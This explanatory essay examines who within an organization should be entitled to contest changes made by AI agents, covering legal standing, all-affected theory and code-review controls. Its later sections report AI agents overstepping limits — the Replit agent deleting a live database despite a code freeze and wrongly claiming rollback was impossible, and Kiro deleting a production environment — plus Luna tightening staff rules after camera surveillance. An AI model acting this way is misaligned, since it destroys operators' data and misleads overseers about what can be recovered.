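# Who has standing to contest changes an AI agent makes inside an organization

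## Agent-made changes and what it means to contest them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools that can edit files, move records, change settings or submit forms. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Organizations now use agents to write software, reroute work and rewrite internal rules, and the people affected are often not the people who gave the agent its task.

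To contest a change is to object to it in a way that obliges someone to review it and respond. Standing, a legal term, is the recognized right to that review. Little research directly addresses who inside an organization should have standing to contest an agent's work. Most of the relevant thinking comes from neighbouring fields, chiefly research on automated decisions about individuals and on how public bodies are held accountable.

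### How an agent changes an organization

An operator, the person or team that deploys and supervises the agent, delegates a task to it and gives it a set of permissions. The agent then repeatedly gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for everything the agent can reach, which depends on its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

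Software development is the clearest example. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works on code stored with GitHub, a hosting service for software projects. A developer assigns it an open issue, such as a bug report. The agent explores the code in a temporary environment, edits it on a branch (a separate line of work), runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the shared code. Each run covers one repository and lasts at most 59 minutes. Customers can also set the agent to run on a schedule or when a certain event occurs, in which case nobody asks for the particular change.

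An agent can often change things that its task does not authorize it to change. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to "update the project". The request does not authorize the agent to edit a coworker's record, but the employee's stored logins may well make that possible. The paper adds that the person who grants the permission is often not the person who later needs a remedy.

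An agent-made change is a lasting alteration to code, a workflow or a policy that an agent carried out or drafted, whether or not a person approved it. The definition includes approved changes because the approver may have read only the agent's own summary, and because approval does not lessen a change's effect on colleagues downstream.

### Code, workflow and policy

Version control, the software that stores past states of a project, shows developers each line of code before and after an edit and lets them restore the earlier state, which is called rollback. People who only use the software see none of this, although the change applies to all of them. But as Shi and DiFranzo point out, reverting a file does not retract a release that others have already copied. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) similarly feared agents with write access because some of the damage they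 could do, such as deleting a database, may be irreversible.

A workflow change alters how work moves through an organization, such as who receives a request, which step comes first, or who can see a record. People in the process will usually notice a difference without knowing why. In one of Shi and DiFranzo's scenarios, a coworker can tell that a record has moved but has no sign that an agent moved it. Workflow changes are also harder to reverse because their effects cross systems. One application may offer an undo function while another has already sent a message or started a formal procedure. Shi and DiFranzo built their scenarios from published research and technical documents, so the scenarios show how such a change can escape notice, but not how often it does.

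Policy changes bind the most people for the least effort. Luna, an AI agent, runs a retail store with two human associates employed by Andon Labs. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna monitors staff through the security cameras. When the cameras showed an associate using a phone at a quiet time of day, Luna rewrote the staff handbook to tighten the rules on phones at work. The new rule covers everyone who works there, including later hires and people who never read the revision. Luna's edit bound only two people, but the same edit at a large retailer could bind thousands. Anyone with access could quickly restore the old text, but that would not undo any warning a manager had already issued under the new one.

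For the purposes of standing, it makes more sense to classify a change by its effect on people than by the type of file edited. A refund limit may be set in a single line of code, so the developer who reviews an edit to that line sees a code change, even though the company's policy has changed for the customer who no longer gets a refund. Customer service agents take policy documents as instructions, so an edit to a document can change how every later customer is treated without any change to the software.

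### Contesting and its neighbours

Several familiar activities resemble contesting, and feedback is the closest. A colleague can comment on a pull request and a customer can fill in a form, but the recipient is free to ignore both. In their audit of 63 public documents, Shi and DiFranzo counted contestability as clearly present only where a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or a remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

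Whoever controls the agent can override its changes. An operator can revert an edit without anyone's agreement, but an employee without that access has to get someone else to act. Auditors choose what to examine and don't need a complaint to begin, but their findings may never reach the person whose work the agent changed. Suing compels an answer, but it takes a legal claim, money and time, and it moves the dispute outside the organization.

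Some researchers use "contest" more broadly. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of real disputes over AI systems, includes public protests and litigation as well as direct appeals to organizations and regulators. It also found that unions and employee groups often contest AI deployments before any immediate harm occurs, which matters for who may object and when. The narrower sense is still more useful here because people don't need standing to protest.

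A standard description of the duty to answer in the study of public administration comes from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European governance, where the actor might be an agency and the forum a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, obtain redress for people without any formal power to impose sanctions. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information.

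This definition is deliberately strict. Transparency does not satisfy it, because publishing information does not put it before a particular body that will scrutinize it. Consultation does not satisfy it either, because people give their views beforehand and nobody has to justify the outcome to them afterwards. So an organization that keeps full logs of its agent's actions, or polls its staff before deployment, has not yet accounted for anything the agent did. Shi and DiFranzo apply the same reasoning to agents, describing a log as possible evidence within an accountability procedure but not a substitute for it.

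Bovens's model needs some adjustment to fit an agent-made change, partly because it is unclear who the actor is. An agent can generate an explanation of its edit, but it cannot resign or pay compensation, so the actor has to be a person or an organization. Several people have usually contributed. A vendor built the agent, an administrator set its permissions, someone wrote the instruction and someone else approved the result. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four options for whom a forum can hold to account: the organization, its most senior official, any member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Proportionate individual blame is the fairest option where punishment is at stake. But someone who contests a handbook rule mostly wants the rule reviewed, and for that purpose treating the organization as the actor is simpler, because the objector doesn't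 have to work out who did what.

The other difficulty is that the model has only two parties, the actor and the forum, and the objector may be neither. An employee who disputes a new rule did not make it and has no power to judge it. Bovens discusses arrangements in which agencies account directly to clients and interest groups, but he doubts that these always amount to full accountability, because the groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. Standing entitles someone who is neither actor nor forum to start the forum's review.

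### An appeal or a design requirement

Contestability is the degree to which a system and the organization around it make objections possible and effective. Researchers broadly agree that it is desirable but disagree about what it involves.

The most common view is that contesting a decision is a form of appeal. In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper on AI ethics that proposed contestability as a principle in its own right. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, redress or related terms. Most of the 65 described contestability as something that happens after a decision. They drew on existing procedures for human decisions, such as an internal complaint followed by an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, and few discussed whether those procedures would suit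 automated decisions. Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, so they are better evidence of what institutions expect to provide than of what the people affected would want.

Lyons and colleagues also describe a case that shows the weakness of relying on appeals. For four years the Australian government used an automated system, now notorious as "robo-debt", to match welfare payments against tax returns and issue debt notices. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the system kept running. The government conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action, and by then many people had never contested their notices.

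The 2019 draft of the Australian principle covered an algorithm that affects a person, and required a process for "that person" to challenge it. *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020) reproduces the later version, which covers significant effects on a "person, community, group or environment" and calls for a process that allows "people" to bring a challenge. Read literally, the later version no longer requires the challenger to be the one affected. The principle is voluntary, so this wording creates no legal right.

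Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that appeals come too late. European data protection law gives individuals a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Almada finds it unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or also those that automated processing effectively shapes. He adds that even where the right plainly applies, people may lack the information to use it, or the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. He proposes "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a requirement at every stage of a system's life, so that people could dispute the assumptions behind a system before it affects anyone.

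Alfrink and colleagues developed this idea into a framework. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarizes it, the framework covers the stages from the first business case through data collection and testing to monitoring after deployment. It combines technical features, such as interactive controls and a way to request human review, with working practices such as third-party oversight.

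Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think this account is too broad. They define contestability as giving the subject of a decision information they can use as a basis for demanding its revocation. They treat whether an organization should be using the system at all as a separate matter of justification. Their practical reason is that evidence of a model's reliability across a whole population has to come from experts rather than applicants, and differs from the evidence one applicant needs to dispute one refusal. This distinction works well for a loan but less well for a rule, because an employee who disputes a new handbook rule is disputing it for everyone it covers, and there may be no separate individual decision to revoke.

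### Why agents strain both views

In the appeal sequence that Lyons and colleagues drew from the submissions, someone makes a decision, the person affected learns of it and receives an explanation, and a review follows on request. When an agent makes changes, the initial decision may be missing. Suppose an agent slightly adjusts the routing of customer calls forty times in a month, and one team ends up with most of the difficult callers. Nobody decided or announced that this team should have them. No single adjustment would seem worth an appeal, and the burden falls on a group rather than one person.

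Huang and Grote analyze only fully automated decisions and set aside cases where a person has the final say. A pull request that a developer reviews and merges is such a case. Almada's uncertainty about which decisions the law covers therefore applies to much of what agents do in organizations.

Designing for contestability assumes a design stage in which the people concerned, or a sample of them, can take part. However, a vendor designs a general-purpose agent once, for customers it has never met, and the changes to a particular workplace come later, from a prompt or a schedule. Even staff who helped design the agent could have had no say over the edit to their handbook. Yurrita and colleagues, who study AI in the public sector, note that most earlier work on contestable AI is theoretical, so there is little practical evidence of how much good design would help.

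Shi and DiFranzo accept that contestability should extend over a system's whole life, but they find that in practice a system can offer controls during use and a complaints channel afterwards without connecting the two to the same action. They propose tracing each consequential action from the permission that allowed it to the procedure for challenging it. This would help the employee whose record moved, but it would do less for the team with the difficult callers, because each of the forty adjustments might pass inspection on its own. The operator could even reverse one adjustment and leave in place the instruction that will produce the next, so an effective objection would have to address the instruction or the permission behind it.

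## Five grounds for a right to object

A person who objects to the instruction behind a series of changes still needs standing to do so. Courts have been deciding who may bring a challenge for much longer than companies have, so their tests of standing are a useful starting point. But courts developed those tests for lawsuits, often against governments, and only some of the reasoning applies to a dispute inside a company.

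### Standing in court

In the United States, the standard test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies had to consult the government's wildlife authorities before funding projects that might threaten endangered species, and a new rule limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Conservation groups sued. Two of their members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where they believed American-backed projects were endangering crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and both hoped to go back some day.

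The Court ruled that this hope did not give the groups standing. A challenger must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either already happening or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the challenged conduct (causation), and a favourable ruling must be likely to repair it (redressability). People whom the government regulates directly usually have little trouble proving this. Proving it is "substantially more difficult" for people who complain about the regulation of someone else, because the harm depends on how the regulated party responds.

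An employee bound by the shop agent Luna's new phone rule would easily pass this test. The team with the difficult callers would have trouble showing that any one of the forty routing adjustments caused its problem, or that reversing that adjustment would fix it. This is another reason to challenge the instruction behind the adjustments.

In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an association has standing to sue for its members if they could have sued on their own, if the interests at stake are relevant to its purpose, and if neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part. North Carolina had banned state quality grades from closed apple containers, forcing Washington State growers to blot out their printed labels or change how they packed. A Washington agency that promoted the state's apples sued on the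 growers' behalf.

North Carolina objected that the agency had no members. The Court replied that the growers were effectively members because they elected the agency's commissioners, paid for it, and were the only people who could serve on it. By this reasoning, an elected staff committee could speak for employees without being a union, but a committee appointed by management probably could not. The remedy also matters, because an order about the future can be presumed to help every injured member, while compensation usually requires each person to prove a loss.

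Australian administrative law lets people challenge government decisions but limits who may appeal. One example, from *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), is that a person needs to have been "affected" by the decision. The paper turns seven features of the Australian system into questions for anyone designing a way to contest automated decisions.

| Feature of Australian administrative law | Questions for the designer |
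|---|---|
| A person needs standing, and a tribunal can review only those decisions that legislation assigns to it. | Should there be limits on who can contest, and on which decisions? |
| Good practice is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. | Is a hearing necessary, and what would make it fair? |
| Notice of a decision comes with information about review. | How will people learn of a decision and of their options? |
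| A person with standing can request a statement of the findings, evidence and reasons. | What does an objector need to know, and can the system supply it? |
| Several kinds of review exist, usually starting inside the agency. | Will a human or an algorithm carry out the review, and is there a further stage? |
| Some reviewers consider whether the decision was right, while courts consider only whether the process was lawful. | Can people contest only the output, or also the data and the decision rules? |
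| Some reviewers can make a new decision, while courts can only send the matter back. | What redress is available, and who decides afresh? |

The lead author drew on her legal training and her experience in government agencies to pick the features, and the questions came from brainstorming. The table can therefore serve as a checklist, but it hasn't been tested. It also leaves open whether to limit who may contest.

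These legal tests mostly start from harm, but people inside an organization also object for other reasons. There are five possible grounds for standing: having authority over the thing changed, being affected by the change, representing people it affects, having a mandate to check it, and having evidence that it is wrong.

### Authority over the thing changed

The person responsible for a codebase, a record or a policy has the simplest grounds for objecting to a change. The organization already knows who that person is, and they usually understand what they're responsible for well enough to see what a change will break. They don't need to control the agent to have a right to object. In Shi and DiFranzo's "update the project" example, the coworker is responsible for the record but has no power to give the agent orders.

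Another argument for giving this ground priority appeals to self-government. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, summarize political theorist Anna Stilz's view that a group with shared values and priorities should be able to run its own affairs, and that giving outsiders influence can undermine this even when the group's decisions affect them. Stilz counts companies and universities among the associations that can govern themselves legitimately without being directly democratic. On this view, a team could settle its own working practices without answering to everyone they affect.

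The person in charge of a policy has often approved the agent's edit or written the instruction that led to it. If only that person could object, many agent-made changes would go unchallenged.

### Being affected

Political theorists have debated this ground at length as the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Its supporters argue that decision-makers are otherwise likely to neglect other people's interests, and that having some say over what happens to you is part of autonomy. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, extends the principle from governments to employers and other organizations. In his version, people should have influence over an organization if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply affect" their important interests.

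The restriction to organizations answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. Similarly, an engineer who has an agent reorder her own to-do list may delay her colleagues, but she can still decide its order.

Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, pointed out that a rule including everyone "actually affected" by a decision cannot identify the participants in advance, because whom the decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who takes part. Goodin would include everyone possibly affected, and he accepts that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Identifying who is affected is much easier once an agent's change has taken effect, because people can observe what it has done. Goodin's problem still applies when the agent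 has only drafted the change.

Fung proposes continually adjusting who has influence, so that people gain it when an organization starts to affect them and lose it when the effects stop. This suits AI agents well because an agent that reroutes work every week may affect different people each time, and a fixed list of permitted objectors would soon be out of date.

Fung also accepts that influence can be indirect, for example through voting for politicians who pass labour laws. His own example of workplace discrimination suggests that staff still need an internal right to object, though a company might argue that this indirect influence is enough. Drawing on work by Susan Sturm, he describes how legislation succeeded against much open exclusion but did less about subtle patterns in mentoring, evaluation and informal contact. Those patterns differ between workplaces, and many firms dealt with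 them by having employees and managers work on the problem together. Many agent-made changes are similarly local, and a general law is unlikely to anticipate them.

Other critics reject the principle itself. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that those who use it to support global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected. Fung and Gray also summarize the argument of Laura Valentini, who could not vote in the Brexit referendum because she was not a British citizen. The result affected her greatly, but she bases her claim to a say on her contribution to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that a decision's content matters more than who takes part in it. An employee could make the same argument about a handbook rule that breaches her contract, since the breach would be just as serious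 if she had been consulted.

These criticisms are mainly about who should share in making a decision. A right of review is much weaker, because the objector gets a hearing but the reviewer still decides. The modest use of the principle that Fung and Gray call a "tripwire" is enough to justify standing. Under it, harm to people who have no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, even if the investigation finds that the real wrong lies elsewhere.

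A narrower test would count only the people a rule binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, examine this test as a basis for voting rights and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. The test is too narrow for organizations. A refund policy, for example, binds the staff who apply it, but the customer who loses a refund has more reason to object.

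Where nobody has a formal right to object, people need managers' attention to be heard. Management research on "stakeholder salience" predicts that managers will pay most attention to a claim when they see the claimant as powerful and the claim as legitimate and urgent. People with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power have to rely on someone else to take it up. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, local residents depended on the state government and the courts. In Fung and Gray's summary, Thomas Christiano adds that the party with the most at stake in a bargain typically has the least power, because a worker who badly needs a job cannot easily walk away. Formal standing would help people in that position most.

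Salience theory describes whom managers notice, and managers can be wrong about whose claims are legitimate. Later critics argue that urgency has no bearing on who counts as a stakeholder, and that the moral legitimacy of the claim matters most. Urgency is a good reason to review an objection to an agent's change sooner, but it is a poor test of whether to review the objection.

### Representation, checking and evidence

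Some changes harm each person too little for anyone to object alone. A representative can combine the forty adjustments that sent the difficult callers to one team into one objection, and can raise it without exposing any one employee to a manager's displeasure. Some countries give elected works councils such rights by law. But a representative may pursue a cause that the people affected do not share. The *Hunt* rule reduces this risk by tying the claim to the association's purpose, but does not remove it. Under the earlier ruling *Hunt* relied on, injury to one member is enough, so an association could challenge a change that most of its members like.

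Other problems may be invisible to the people they harm. Lyons and colleagues note that individual appeals may not reveal a bias built into an algorithm, and that third-party audits, which measure the algorithm's performance against set goals, may be better at finding one. An auditor or safety officer with a mandate to check can look for such a bias without showing an injury.

But checkers mostly answer to whoever appointed them. Fung cites a study that asked leaders of international aid and development organizations to whom they should be accountable, and their answers included the people their programmes serve. When asked to whom they actually were accountable, they said mainly donors and board members, through financial audits and programme evaluations. A company that left all objections to its auditors could end up just as unaccountable to its staff and customers.

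Evidence is the hardest ground to classify, because the person who spots a mistake may have no role in the matter and no stake in it. The mistake is still real, and an agent can make more changes than the people in charge have time to read. But Fung and Gray report what Jennifer Rubenstein calls the "exclusive face" of the all-affected principle, which holds that people whom a decision does not affect should have no influence over it. Rubenstein is chiefly concerned with philanthropies and other groups whose well-off leaders make choices on behalf of others. That concern applies more to an outsider's preferences than to facts an outsider points out. Someone in another department should not decide how a team shares its night shifts, but can reasonably tell the team that the agent misread the data.

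### From comment to reversal

Standing gives people the right to a review, but those who object may also want other powers. Five distinct powers, from weakest to strongest, are commenting on a change, receiving reasons for it, obtaining a review, suspending the change during the review, and reversing it.

A person may hold one of these powers without the next. A customer with a feedback form can comment but has no right to an explanation. A stronger power can also be of little use without a weaker one. Lyons and colleagues describe how twelve Houston teachers and their union went to court over a statistical system that the school district used to evaluate and sometimes dismiss teachers. The system's maker treated its code and method as trade secrets. The teachers successfully argued that they had too little information to meaningfully challenge the dismissals.

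More people should be entitled to the reasons for an agent's change than to a review of it. In the Australian system, someone who already has standing can request a statement of reasons. But an employee who can see only that a record has moved may need the reasons to find out whether the change affects her, and so whether she has standing.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes a "credible second look" for when AI systems exercise power over the public. People need to know whether they are eligible, and an impartial reviewer has to reconsider the matter by a published deadline, give reasons and provide a remedy that fixes the problem. The company under challenge should not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears. Abiri warns that without these conditions, people learn from appeals that the process is only a performance. The same would happen inside a company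 that invited objections but couldn't act on them. The reviewer, though not the objector, therefore needs the power to reverse a change or to make someone else reverse it.

### An invented example: the on-call rota

Suppose 40 engineers at a software company take turns being on call to fix overnight outages. One engineer covers each night, and the policy shares the nights equally, so everyone works about nine a year. Their manager, who operates an AI agent, tells it to reduce the time it takes to fix outages. The agent ranks the engineers by how quickly they resolved past alerts, then rewrites the policy so that the ten fastest cover half of all nights. The manager reads the agent's summary and approves the change. Those ten engineers now work about 18 nights a year each, and the other 30 about six. The agent's ranking is unreliable because it counted alerts that had cleared by themselves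 as quick repairs.

| Person | Ground | Powers that the ground supports |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, as operator | Authority | All five, but not the role of reviewer when others object |
| An engineer with more night shifts | Being affected | Comment, reasons and review, with suspension if the new shifts are about to begin |
| A union representative | Representation | The same as the engineer, for remedies that apply to the whole group |
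| An internal auditor | Mandate to check | Comment, reasons, and a review of how the change won approval |
| A customer | Being affected, but indirectly | Comment, and a review of any outage that harmed them |
| A colleague in finance who spots the error | Evidence | Comment, and a review of the error |

The manager doesn't need standing to restore the old policy. But she is a poor judge of other people's complaints about the result, because she set the agent's goal and approved what it did.

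An engineer with 18 nights would meet even the American test. The extra nights are a personal injury, the new policy caused them, and restoring the old one would end them. There is also a good case for suspending the change during the review, because no reviewer can give back nights already worked. But reversing the change would give each of the 30 other engineers about three more nights a year, so they have as much right to defend it as the ten have to contest it, and a fair reviewer would hear both groups.

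The same split creates a problem for the union representative. Night work is clearly relevant to a union's purpose, and restoring the old policy would not require any individual to take part, although a claim for extra pay probably would. But if all 40 engineers are members, the representative also represents the 30 who are better off under the new policy, and could decide not to object. The engineers with more nights should therefore keep their own right to object.

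The auditor would be more interested in how the change came about. If the manager approved a policy for 40 people after reading only a summary, the same may have happened with other policies the agent edited. An audit could lead to a better approval process while leaving this rota in place.

A customer has a weaker claim because the policy affects customers only through the engineers. Tired engineers might take longer to fix an outage, or the faster ones might fix it sooner. The Supreme Court found this kind of harm difficult to establish because it depends on how other people respond. A customer who lost money in a long outage can complain about the outage, but that doesn't give them a say in who works which nights.

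The colleague in finance has suffered no injury, represents nobody and has no duty to check. But her evidence undermines the change regardless of how anyone thinks nights should be divided, and the people with a stake may never look at the alert data. If the company heard objections only from people the policy affects, she would have to find an engineer willing to raise the error for her.

### Open standing and its costs

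Her case is the best argument for open standing, which would let anyone obtain a review. But in *Lujan*, the leading American authority, the Court held that a person with no concrete injury could not sue over a grievance shared by the public at large, even though the Endangered Species Act allowed any person to sue over a breach. The Court reasoned that the separation of powers leaves protecting the public interest to Congress and the President, not the courts. An internal review at a company has no such constitutional limit, so management can open it to whomever it likes, and the main question is how much of a burden that would be.

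The available evidence comes from social media rather than workplaces. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 users about platforms' decisions to remove content. In it, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how or did not expect a reply. If so many people with something at stake stay silent, people with nothing at stake will probably object even less often. Objections could be more common in a workplace, where staff may know the procedure better, rival teams could use objections to slow each other down, and an employee could have an AI agent write a dozen in a few minutes.

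The number of objections is also a poor guide to the work they create. If 50 people dispute the rota for the same reason, one review can deal with them all, while five unrelated complaints may need five reviews. The work depends even more on what everyone is allowed to do. Comments are quick to read, but full reviews take up reviewers' limited time. If everyone could trigger an automatic suspension, anyone with a grudge could stop any change. It is therefore easy to defend letting everyone comment and submit evidence, but hard to justify letting everyone suspend changes.

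Reviews fall in between, and an organization could limit them without turning away outsiders who are right. American federal courts demand more proof as a case proceeds. General allegations may be enough at first, but the challenger later needs specific facts and, at trial, evidence to support them. In the same way, a company could let anyone file an objection but require some evidence from people without a stake before starting a full review. The finance colleague could meet that requirement by pointing to a few alerts that had cleared on their own.

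Research on voting suggests two further methods. Angell and Huseby compare ways of weighting votes, one of which gives people more weight the more a decision affects them. The equivalent for objections would be to review those from the most affected people first. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that would give everyone the same total voting power, to distribute as they wish. A company could adapt this by allowing each employee a fixed number of reviews a year. People would then save their objections for changes that mattered to them, but those whose work the agent changed most often would run out first. The limit would be fairer if it applied only when people objected to changes that didn't affect them.

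## Review by operators and engineers

Software engineers object to one another's changes every day, and their tools can block a change until someone deals with the objection. This makes code review the most developed procedure most companies have for contesting an agent's work. Standing in code review depends almost entirely on authority, since people who can edit the code can block an edit to it and everyone else can at most comment.

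### From task to deployment

Suppose a developer at a bank asks Copilot, GitHub's agent, to cut the idle time before customers are logged out to two minutes instead of ten. A colleague in customer support knows that many older customers need more than two minutes to read a statement. If she can see the issue that describes the task, she can comment on it, but the developer doesn't have to reply, and the agent may finish within the hour.

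The agent first works on a branch, where its edits affect nobody. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that the agent acts only on comments that mention it by name and come from someone with write access (permission to edit the repository). This stops outsiders from giving it orders, but it also means the support worker's comment has no effect unless a developer takes it up. According to shinyay (2026), in *GitHub Weekly Changelog Deep Dive*, the agent has been able since April 2026 to write code on a branch without opening a pull request. Colleagues then get no request to review the code until someone opens a pull request.

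By default, a person also has to press a button before code from the Copilot coding agent can trigger a project's automated workflows, which run tests and may have access to passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this to the treatment of an outside contributor and introduces a setting that lets administrators remove the approval requirement.

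People with write access can approve a pull request or request changes. In a repository that requires approvals, a request for changes blocks the merge until the reviewer approves or someone dismisses the review. The newsletter Main Branch reports that anyone with write access could previously dismiss a review, and that administrators can now choose who is allowed to. Without that setting, the developer who wanted the shorter logout could dismiss a colleague's objection to it.

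After the merge, deployment puts the code into the live service. Some companies deploy every merged change automatically, so the pull request is the last chance to object before customers notice a difference.

| Step | Who can object | What stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Anyone who can see the issue | The operator withdraws the task |
| Branch | Anyone who can see it, though the agent acts only on comments from people with write access | The operator stops the agent or deletes the branch |
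| Pull request | Anyone who can see it may comment; people with write access may request changes | A request for changes, if the repository requires approvals |
| Required approval | Eligible reviewers | Too few approvals |
| Merge | People with permission to merge | A failed mandatory test, or a refusal to merge |
| Deployment | Release managers, a change approval board, engineers on call | A refused release, or a rollback afterwards |

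### Code owners, second approvers and boards

Many projects keep a file that lists code owners, the people or teams responsible for each part of the code. When a pull request changes their part, GitHub automatically asks them to review it. GitHub requires their approval only if an administrator has turned on that setting, and approval from one listed owner is then enough.

Code ownership settles who has authority over what before a dispute arises, so nobody has to argue about standing. But the list assigns owners by file, not by who is affected by a change. If the bank's security team owns the file that contains the logout time, nobody in customer support would be asked to review a change to it.

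Under the two-person rule, nobody can put a change into effect alone. The second person is normally the one who reviews the code. If an agent writes the code, the developer who set the task could claim to be the reviewer, and would then have both requested and approved the change. GitHub currently prevents this in repositories that require approvals. Its *Review output from Copilot* tells developers, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count", and another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says this is to ensure an independent review before the merge.

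If the engineers in the on-call example had kept their rota policy in such a repository, the manager could not have approved the agent's rewrite alone. But the rule has no effect in repositories that require no approvals, and it doesn't guarantee much independence, because the second reviewer may be on the same team and working to the same deadline.

The second reviewer may no longer have to be a person either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can count an approval from Copilot's reviewing tool towards the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the tool to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Together the two settings appear to allow code that Copilot wrote to pass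 on Copilot's approval alone. That may be acceptable for spelling corrections in documentation, but it would be a poor way to approve a rota or a refund limit, because the people affected would lose the only step at which somebody else had to check the change.

Some companies also have a change approval board, a committee from outside the team that must agree before a change goes live. A board can include people from customer support or legal who would never see a pull request. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 23,000 samples by DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery. The analysis found that approval by an external board delayed releases and was not associated with more stable systems. That finding concerns outages, so a board might still be worth the delay if it gave the support worker a way to raise the logout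 problem, which would never show up as an outage.

### The Amazon outages

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had opted to "delete and recreate the environment".

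A change like that would normally have needed a second person's approval. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers in this case had not needed a second approval. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* describes the usual requirement as sign-off from two people. Either way, the rule did not apply to an agent acting with an engineer's access to the live system.

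Amazon replied the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests authorization by default but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

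The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides were by then disagreeing about which part of the company was involved.

Their accounts of the December interruption are largely compatible. In both, an engineer had more access than intended and an agent used it. Calling it "user error" assigns blame but doesn't explain why nobody else had a chance to object before the agent deleted the environment. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which addresses that gap. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access by an agent.

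Amazon's shopping site was down for nearly six hours in March 2026. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

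Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The newspaper quoted a document and Amazon denied introducing a requirement, so both could be right if the company drafted the rule but never applied it. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon says this happened.

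The briefing note also changed before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes, and credits the Financial Times with having seen both versions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC with the same discovery. Amazon's published statement disputes the role of AI in the outages but does not mention the deletion. The deletion may have been a correction, since the original wording was misleading if AI tools played a part in only one incident. It may also have hidden an embarrassing pattern. Either way, an engineer arguing that the company was deploying agents too quickly would have lost the best supporting document.

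A sign-off rule for "AI-assisted changes" would have covered the engineer who took bad advice from the wiki, but a rule for code written by agents would not. Requiring senior sign-off also adds work for the people who already do most of the checking. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors.

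### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

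A freeze is an objection made in advance to every change. Lemkin operated the agent and owned the application, so nobody had a better right to impose one. The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the agent's instructions, while the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not edit.

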